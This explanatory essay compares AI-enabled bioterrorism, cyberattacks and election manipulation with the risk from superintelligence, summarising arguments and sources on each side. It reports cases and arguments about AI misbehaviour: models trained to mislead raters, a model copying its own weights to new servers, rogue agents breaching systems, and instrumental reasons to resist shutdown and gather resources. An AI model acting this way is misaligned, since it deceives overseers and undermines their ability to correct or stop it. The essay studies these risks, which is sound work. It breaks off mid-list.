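# AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberattacks and election manipulation compared with superintelligence as the more pressing risk

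## The risks being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm in at least two ways. People could use it to harm others, for instance by spreading a disease, breaking into computer networks or deceiving voters. Or a company or government could build a system far more capable than any human, with aims nobody intended, and be unable to stop it. Researchers, company leaders and officials have argued for more than a decade about which danger deserves attention first, and some think it is a mistake to choose between them. The argument matters because skilled people and research money are scarce. It is also confused, because participants use several key terms in different senses.

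### Misuse

Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, with the system supplying labour or knowledge that the user lacks. In fraud, for example, a criminal uses an AI tool to copy the voice of an executive or a relative, then asks the victim for money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, cites cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to impostors. Bioterrorism, cyberattacks and election manipulation dominate the comparison with superintelligence because their worst cases are much larger than those of fraud.

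Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin by people outside government, acting in small groups or even alone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count 15 countries that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, but they suspect that non-state groups may now be the larger risk. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people and wanted to bring about the end of the world. Aum used a chemical weapon, so the attack is weak evidence of how hard bioterrorism is, but it shows that people who want mass death exist and sometimes organise. AI might supply expertise by explaining the science and helping a novice past mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt. The harm could range from a few deaths to a pandemic, since a contagious disease keeps spreading without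 further effort from the attacker.

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer, network or device, often to steal or destroy data. Criminal gangs do this for money, and states for intelligence or sabotage. The harm ranges from a stolen password to a failed power grid. AI systems can find flaws in software and write malicious code, which lets the same number of attackers attempt more attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix the flaws first, so the net effect depends on which side uses it better.

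Governments, parties or hired operators manipulate elections to get a particular result, usually through influence operations, which are covert and coordinated attempts to sway public opinion or a vote. AI can write the messages, fabricate recordings of candidates and hold conversations with many voters at once. The harm is that voters choose based on false beliefs or stop trusting any source, which is harder to define and measure than deaths or stolen money. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which works without its target's full awareness, from honest persuasion by argument, but they concede that researchers disagree about where the line falls. A party that openly uses AI to argue its case is not misusing it in the sense meant here.

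Whether AI makes any of these things more likely depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Uplift is expensive to measure, and the law makes it harder to measure for weapons. Researchers therefore rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) can do, usually under laboratory conditions. A model can do very well on such a test and still give an attacker little more help than a textbook would.

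Developers try to limit uplift with safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, filters and account bans that stop a model from giving harmful help. These depend on the developer's control over access. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards. Society then has to rely on resilience, its ability to block, absorb and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attacker has. Vaccines and data backups both add to this resilience.

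### Superintelligence

A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Worries about machines beyond human control date from the early days of computing, when Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced them. The feared scenario also requires misalignment and loss of control, because high ability alone would not make such a system dangerous.

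Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Its training had rewarded reaching the place and reaching the coin equally, and the agent had learned to reach the place. In other cases the fault lies in the reward itself. One group of researchers trained AI systems on human ratings of their answers, and the systems became better at convincing the raters that their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly. This result is closer to the serious worry about misalignment than the coin experiment is, because the training rewarded the systems for misleading the people who checked their answers.

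Still, nobody lost control of either system. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The closest thing to an example is a laboratory experiment in which a model copied program code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers after researchers had presented them to it as its own. The researchers could end that experiment at any time, but they could not have stopped a much more capable system that copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could find and delete the copies.

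Bengio and colleagues argue that a significant loss of control would require an AI system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the access to do so. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. People could also lose control more slowly, by handing over too many decisions to AI, but the superintelligence scenario concerns a system that actively seizes control.

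The boundary between misuse and misalignment is not always clear. Someone could order a capable system to escape control, and Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use. A superintelligence could also obey an owner who wants to kill people. A workable test is whose aim produces the harm. The case is misuse if the aim is the attacker's, however powerful the system, and misalignment if no human chose the aim.

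### Catastrophic and existential risk

The two sides also disagree about how bad the worst case is. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large but recoverable harm, while an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) draws a similar distinction between "endurable" disasters, which victims can recover from or learn to live with, and "terminal" ones. It classes a risk as existential if it is both terminal and global.

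A catastrophe can kill a large share of humanity without being existential. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Black Death's toll at 200 million people, which as a share of today's population would be about four billion, yet humanity recovered. Existential catastrophes include extinction and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. *Existential Risk*, a later paper, has a definition that covers both, since it includes any permanent destruction of the potential for desirable future development.

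Researchers use the word "catastrophic" in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues use it in their title to include existential risks, and other researchers set the minimum damage for a catastrophe at different levels, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little without its threshold. The distinction between catastrophic and existential risks also doesn't match the one between misuse and superintelligence exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an engineered pandemic could threaten humanity's existence, which would make bioterrorism an existential risk, while a loss of control over AI that people eventually reversed would be a catastrophic one.

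### The meanings of "near-term"

People often call misuse the near-term risk and superintelligence the long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers on AI ethics used this pair of words and found four separate questions folded into it:

- when the harm comes
- what capability it needs, from the systems of today to far more advanced ones
- how certain and well understood it is
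- how severe it is

A single author sometimes uses more than one of the four criteria. In a 2017 careers guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society already faces, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term by one and long-term by another. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of injustice from algorithms already in use, which requires no new technology but might shape inequality for generations.

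AI-enabled bioterrorism could come soon, since it might need only today's AI systems or slightly better ones. But nobody has a firm estimate of its likelihood, and its worst case is enormous. In both respects it looks more like superintelligence than like voice-cloning fraud. An argument for prioritizing misuse because it is "near-term" should therefore specify whether it rests on timing or on evidence, because the evidence is much stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others.

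Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between working on extreme harms and working on well-understood ones is a central cause of the split between the two camps. They cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng asked how anyone could work productively on a problem so remote from experience, which is an objection about certainty rather than timing. Some of the disagreement is also moral, such as whether people owe more to those alive now than to those who will live later.

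Here "near-term" describes harm that is already happening or could happen within the next few years. The term implies nothing about how likely or severe the harm is, or about whether superintelligence is also near.

### How the dispute formed

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known case for worrying about superintelligence. It argued that building such a system would probably end in catastrophe unless people took great care over its design and governance. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem today. Also in 2016, the scholar Kate Crawford called such fears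 a distraction from the problems AI was already causing.

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, set out a separate agenda for AI misuse. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before and had 26 authors, from universities, think tanks, companies and campaign groups. It covers only deliberate harm, not accidents, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, and so open to more attackers, to make new attacks possible, and to make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security. The report includes cyberattacks and propaganda, but the physical attacks in its summary involve drones and driverless cars. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism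 first in their list of malicious uses.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation" (2018) left superhuman AI outside its main scope but did not dismiss it. Its conclusion warned that highly capable systems might come with a "just add your own goals" property, which would let anyone who obtained one use it for any purpose. The groups of people concerned about misuse and about superintelligence have always overlapped. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the paper's 26 authors, and five years later, as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he signed the best-known warning about extinction from AI.

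That warning was the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so a signatory might have had in mind a rogue superintelligence, an engineered plague, or both. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

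Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that the risks worth attention "are real and here now". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, published on the website fast.ai the day after the statement, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It added that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

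At the end of June, *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Price (2023) quotes the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and replies that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An earlier response, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once.

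Large-scale misuse, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, is no more a harm of "today" than superintelligence is, so the editorial's headline would seem to count against both. The incidents recorded so far point more to smaller harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) finds that misuse, threats to reliable information and threats to critical systems are already the more pronounced risks. However, it draws partly on a database of reported incidents, which will include many cases of fraud but cannot include catastrophes that have not happened yet.

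AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring these models are still imperfect.

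## The case for putting misuse first

Most people who put misuse first accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous, but they argue that money and attention are limited and should go to misuse first. Malicious people already exist, AI systems can already help them or soon will, some of the harm has already happened, and defenders know ways to reduce it. A superintelligence would cause a catastrophe only after a series of further developments, and experts dispute every one of them.

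### Attackers and tools that already exist

Lingenfelter (2026) argues in *The Threat Does Not Need to Be Superintelligent* that nobody has to explain how a machine might come to want to do harm, because people already commit fraud, spy, watch dissidents and break into computers. The bad actor has the purpose, and the model "supplies leverage." Security has often depended on attackers not having enough experts, fluent writers or patience. A model that does hundreds of ordinary tasks quickly and consistently makes up for these shortages, even if it is no cleverer than a human specialist. Lingenfelter therefore considers superintelligence the wrong threshold for alarm, and would ask instead which harmful abilities have become cheap and accessible enough to change who can act.

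This is the strongest part of the case because terrorists exist and some already use AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using AI for years in combat and daily operations as well as for propaganda. It also cites a November 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, that obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. But terrorists made viable plans long before chatbots existed, so the audit is better evidence that safeguards are weak than that AI makes terrorists more capable.

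Some terrorism specialists are less alarmed. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in May 2026, argues that many of the anticipated threats remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Chatbots now meet most of these criteria, though perhaps not reliability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If that forecast is right, misuse would be common, but most of it would fall well short of catastrophe.

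The best figures for harm so far concern fraud. Lingenfelter cites the FBI's internet crime centre, which recorded more than 22,000 complaints connected with AI in 2025 and more than $893 million in losses, but concedes that AI did not necessarily cause all of that fraud. Lingenfelter's other main source is a September 2026 report by Anthropic on malicious use of its models, which covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons and biology. The cyberattacks it describes were familiar kinds that had become cheaper to carry out. The case for putting misuse first has to be made separately for each kind of misuse, because evidence of fraud does not show that bioterrorism, which would be more severe, is likely.

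The claim that defenders know the remedies also holds better for some threats than for others. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, two other Montreal professors and Google vice-president Agüera y Arcas, recommends treating AI manipulation as organisations treat phishing, with training and software. It adds that predicting how a superintelligence might manipulate people gives regulators nothing concrete to do. Training and software are reasonable defences against scams, but they help much less against a pathogen designed with an open-weight model, because no company can refuse the request or ban the account.

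### The steps to a superintelligence catastrophe

Richards and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, and ask what else would have to happen for humans to go extinct. One species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI systems do not compete with people for resources, because people supply their power, chips and networks, and a superintelligence would presumably protect its suppliers. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole physical economy, from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories. It could kill large numbers of people directly only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints", because at each one people could see that the danger was becoming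 real and would have a chance to intervene.

A superintelligence might, however, persuade people to build the power stations or deploy the weapons for it. The essay raises this possibility and answers that society should tackle the manipulation that already happens, often on behalf of human scammers. That policy is sensible but not very reassuring, because phishing training would be a poor defence against a system far more persuasive than any human. A system's dependence on people also gives it a reason to keep them alive only until it can replace them.

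The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, gives two further reasons for doubt. The first is that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, but this assumes that good values come with intelligence, which is one of the main points in dispute. The second is that people could fight back with comparably powerful AI systems, which assumes that developers will have managed to align those systems.

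The probability of a long chain of events depends on whether its steps are independent. If extinction needed five independent steps, each with even odds, the probability would be about 3%. But a superintelligence would presumably speed up robotics and automation too, making later steps more likely. If the first step had even odds and made each of the other four 90% likely, the probability would be about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but a scenario is not necessarily remote just because it has many disputed steps.

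### Limited money and attention

Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many risks. Richards and colleagues compare rogue AI with an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but attracts relatively little money because it is so unlikely. They liken the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite penalty for disbelief makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. By the same reasoning, if extinction is infinitely bad, any probability of it above zero outweighs every other concern. They also argue that anyone who found extinction plausible should want to stop all AI research, and they suspect that most AI researchers do not want this.

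Later events have weakened the behavioural argument. Pazzanese (2026) reported in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since urged a slowdown, and that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models over safety concerns. The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is tiny, and Franzen quotes an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, of more than a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Hubinger may be badly wrong, but a 10% chance of extinction would deserve serious attention even without assuming an infinite loss.

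The worry about distraction has some historical support. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. But Lawson also objects to predictions of AI-enabled cyber catastrophe. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replies that cyber policy has followed this pattern for thirty years, and that journalists treat the worry of serious people as evidence of the danger. If limited attention is a reason to discount speculative scenarios, that reason also applies to the largest misuse scenarios.

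### Which misuse comes first

People who worry about misuse disagree about which kind matters most. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) puts "more urgent AI risks" ahead of superintelligence without specifying them. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks existential risks that result from human decisions. It excludes takeover by a misaligned AI, so it compares kinds of misuse without arguing that misuse as a whole comes first. The US government's list of threats is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (March 2026). The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* summarises its coverage of AI.

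| Source | Main concern | Bioterrorism, cyberattacks and election manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | Surveillance, manipulation and military misuse | Cybersecurity and disinformation, but not bioterrorism |
| Brookings, July 2025 | "More urgent" risks, unspecified | None of the three |
| Martin, undated | War | Bioweapons and cyberattacks as the main near-term weapons; persuasion and misinformation as threats to society |
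| Lingenfelter, September 2026 | Cheaper and larger-scale versions of existing crimes | Biology, cyberattacks and influence operations |
| Franzen, September 2026 | People using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another | Central claim singles out none of the three |
| ODNI, March 2026, in The Defense Post's summary | Adversaries' military power, cyber capabilities and global influence | Cyberattacks and influence, but not bioterrorism |

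Only Lingenfelter and Martin cover all three of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and election manipulation, and both treat elections as part of a wider problem of propaganda and persuasion. Martin ranks war first, arguing that it has clear routes to mass destruction and more precedent than an AI takeover, but acknowledges that the scores behind this ranking rest on intuition. Richards and colleagues begin their list with mass surveillance, though they later call the manipulation of people by other people "perhaps foremost". The US assessment is about rival states, so military power naturally features prominently.

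Martin also draws on a 2019 survey of researchers that fits poorly with the misuse-first view. Going by median answers, the researchers assigned only around 40% of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI to war, misuse and "other" scenarios combined, and the rest to various forms of AI takeover. However, they rated their confidence in these estimates at a median of 2 out of 7, so the survey is weak evidence for either side.

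The place of elections on such lists may depend partly on politics. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress when presenting the 2026 assessment that the agencies had found no evidence of foreign threats to the November midterms. The Standing's *Gabbard's 2026 threat assessment drops climate and foreign election-interference analysis* (2026) describes this as a departure from earlier findings and reports that critics said the assessment was being made to fit White House messaging.

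### What AI company leaders fear

In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported privately asking almost every AI leader which risk worried them most, and almost all named a deadly pathogen. Axios called this scenario plausible but not likely. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons and calling for more safeguards.

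In an April interview with Axios, excerpted in Briefly's *Behind the Curtain*, Altman said he expected "significant threats we have to mitigate from cyber" within a year and thought terrorist groups could try to use models to create new pathogens. In September, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

These leaders know their own models better than outsiders do, which is a reason to listen to them. But their private answers are anonymous and brief, and do not show that they rank misuse above loss of control. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Fear of bioterrorism could also benefit companies that keep their weights private, since open-weight models are harder to police.

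Alongside the leaders' fears, Axios cites a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. They gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both figures assume efforts to reduce the risk, and without them both exceed 20%. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack that did enough economic damage would therefore count even if it killed nobody, so the 12% figure is not the probability of an engineered plague.

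### Predictions about a first major attack

Many of the claims above are too vague to prove wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026) instead makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. A pre-mortem assumes that a failure has happened and works out what would have caused it. This one looks for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments.

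In an interview with Pazzanese, Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds taken from AI laws. The death toll used in the survey of 272 researchers is 20,000 times higher, so an attack could easily confirm the Belfer predictions without meeting the survey's definition of a catastrophe.

Casper described two of the expectations. The first is that the harm will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, the kinds that companies and government AI institutes mainly test for. The second is that the model will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. Neither is a bold prediction, since the paper's scope already limits the attack to those three kinds, and the second would be wrong only if the attacker used a closed model with good safeguards. It is useful in practice because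 it directs attention to choices that companies and governments can still change.

Some people who worry about misuse also criticize the focus on exotic weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Juelich, a co-author of the Belfer paper, found Boko Haram using AI in ordinary fighting. The predictions do not cover election manipulation, and a threshold of deaths and dollars would be a poor way to detect it.

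### The argument without the claim that AI is weak

The weakest premise in older versions of the case is that AI remains far from human ability. In July 2025 Brookings judged that companies were "not very close" to a system that could threaten people, and that there was plenty of time. It cited signs that progress had slowed and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal human technician. In 2023 Richards and colleagues had pointed out that AI systems invented facts and failed at causal reasoning. Advances in software and mathematics since then show that progress had not stalled, and arguments from AI's weakness no longer work.

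Brookings also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in every area. They could still be right, but the question was only about scaling, and doubting that route does not imply that other routes would take a long time.

Misuse is also no longer the only source of observed harm. Pazzanese reports that during 2026 rogue AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia. If no person chose those targets, the breaches were cases of misalignment. They fell far short of human extinction, as do observed forms of misuse such as voice-cloning fraud.

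Much of the argument still holds. Attention is as limited as before. Lingenfelter's point about leverage becomes stronger as models improve, because a more capable model gives a malicious person more help. The physical checkpoints also remain, since a proof or a computer program does not build a mine or a power station, though more capable AI could shorten the time between checkpoints.

The contrast in timing no longer holds. The case for putting misuse first now has to rest on certainty, since malicious people undoubtedly exist and some of the harm they do with AI is measurable. That supports spending a large share of today's effort on misuse, but not postponing work on superintelligence. Even Brookings wrote that safety measures would become necessary as AI moved towards general intelligence, so anyone who accepted its reasoning in 2025 has grounds to reconsider its ranking now.

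## The case for putting superintelligence first

People who put superintelligence first mostly accept that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI. They expect humanity to survive that misuse but doubt it would survive a superintelligence with the wrong aims. They argue that AI that does AI research could soon far exceed human ability. A very capable system would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, whatever its goal. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give such a system good aims, and a failure might leave nobody able to try again.

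Bostrom worked out the argument about goals in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, make the whole case most bluntly. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the conclusion in its title.

### AI that improves AI

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the modern version of the argument. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, a company can run many copies of them and get a better system sooner. Copies of that system then do the next round of research faster. The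 size of the workforce would depend on the company's supply of chips rather than on hiring. 80,000 Hours thinks a company might be able to run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer, a range too wide to settle how fast the process would go.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay, gives reasons to doubt that AI progress would stall near the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can enlarge a computer by adding chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days. Go is a poor guide to the speed of AI research, though, because a program can quickly play itself millions of times, while experiments on large models are slow and need a lot of computing power. MIRI concedes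 that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, but expects it to find ways to reduce the testing it needs.

Even people who expect an intelligence explosion disagree about its size. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guessed that full automation of AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one year, rather than ten or more. Governments, which can take years to pass a law, would struggle to keep up, but there would be some time to notice mistakes.

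In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea altogether. He calls self-improving AI a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s and argues that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence. He is right that saying "the models will work it out" leaves out the technical details. But the idea's age is not evidence against it, and developers have repeatedly built capable systems without understanding how they work inside. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are a better guide than either of his arguments.

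### Instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that great ability need not come with good aims. If it did, superintelligence would be much less worrying. The paper's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be superb at all of these and care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis is about what is possible and does not imply that a bad goal is likely.

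Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, makes a prediction. Some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- staying in operation, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around
- keeping the same final goal, because a future self with a different goal would stop working towards the present one
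- becoming more intelligent
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources

A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to stop people from shutting it down or giving it another task, because it would then calculate fewer digits. It would also have reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate more. Neither requires it to fear death or be hostile to people. Limiting the goal does not necessarily prevent this. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps using resources to check the count, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values.

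The paper qualifies its prediction in ways that popular versions tend to omit. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or faces rivals of similar power. The prediction is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence without serious opponents, and weaker for the first systems slightly above human level, which might do better by trading with people. MIRI answers that trade protects the weaker side only while it remains worth trading with, just as people kept most of their horses only until they had cars, then turned the surplus into glue.

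### The difficulty of setting a system's aims

Instrumental convergence would matter less if developers could choose a system's final goal and be sure that the system had it. MIRI divides this problem into "outer alignment", which means picking the right goal, and "inner alignment", which means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because developers adjust a modern model's weights until its behaviour scores well rather than writing goals into it. Several different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin.

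MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, but people ended up with rough substitutes for that goal, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI fears that an AI system's substitute goals would likewise seem fine in training but fail once the system had far more options. Training on human ratings would not fix this, since people cannot rate plans they do not understand. Ordinary tests would not catch it either, because a system that sought power would have reason to behave well until it could take it.

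The analogy is limited because natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can inspect a model, change its training and try again. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also maintain that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the models' lapses can do more damage (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). MIRI's evidence supports the claim that no reliable method exists, but it gives much less support to the claim that researchers will almost certainly fail to find one in time.

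### One attempt

Engineers usually make dangerous technology safe by learning from failures. The Apollo 1 fire of 1967 killed all three of its crew, but NASA traced the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. NASA could learn from the fire because it understood its rocket well enough to find the fault and because the fire left the agency intact. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement, to argue that both conditions would be missing with superintelligence.

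Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the argument as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. After it, the system could do both. Researchers can test their methods only on the weaker systems, but those methods must work on the stronger one the first time. There might be no second chance because, in Adler's example, a misaligned superintelligence could spread across the internet like a virus, and nobody could then unplug it.

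How much this should worry people depends on how much systems just below the threshold differ from those just above it. If the two are very similar, lessons from one will mostly carry over to the other. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one participant considered the possibility of having three years to work on near-human systems. They agreed that gradual progress would give research on controlling these systems a better chance, but thought the work might still be too fast and sloppy to save anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so they doubt that weaker systems would give a clear warning.

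It would be too late to start developing ways to control an AI system once it could resist correction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, similarly argues that some institutional measures, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

### Why misuse ranks lower

Even terrible attacks usually leave survivors and governments that can respond. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. They think people could still change course after such a disaster, but that humanity would already have lost once a hostile superintelligence existed. This is a reason to rank misuse lower on the severity of its worst case, not on its likelihood, and it would not apply to a pathogen that could kill everyone.

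Societies also do not always learn from the disasters they survive. The same essay criticizes the failure to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after the Covid pandemic, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. If societies respond this badly, they might suffer several disasters, and the difference between a recoverable risk and an unrecoverable one becomes less comforting.

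The second reason is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. In 2015, as OpenAI was starting up, Altman told an interviewer that "many, many AIs" would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015). Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that AI could help with defence but points out that the defenders' own systems would have to be safe first. On this view, control comes first partly because defence against misuse depends on it. Defenders can still be at a disadvantage with the same tools, because an attacker may need to release a disease only once, while defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

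Someone can put superintelligence first and still consider misuse a serious risk. 80,000 Hours warns that automated research could produce new weapons faster than anyone could build protections against them, so an intelligence explosion would make misuse worse as well.

### Bengio's more cautious version

Bengio worries about superhuman AI without treating extinction as the expected result. The FAQ asks readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

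- *P*<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- *P*<sub>B</sub>: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- *P*<sub>C</sub>: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
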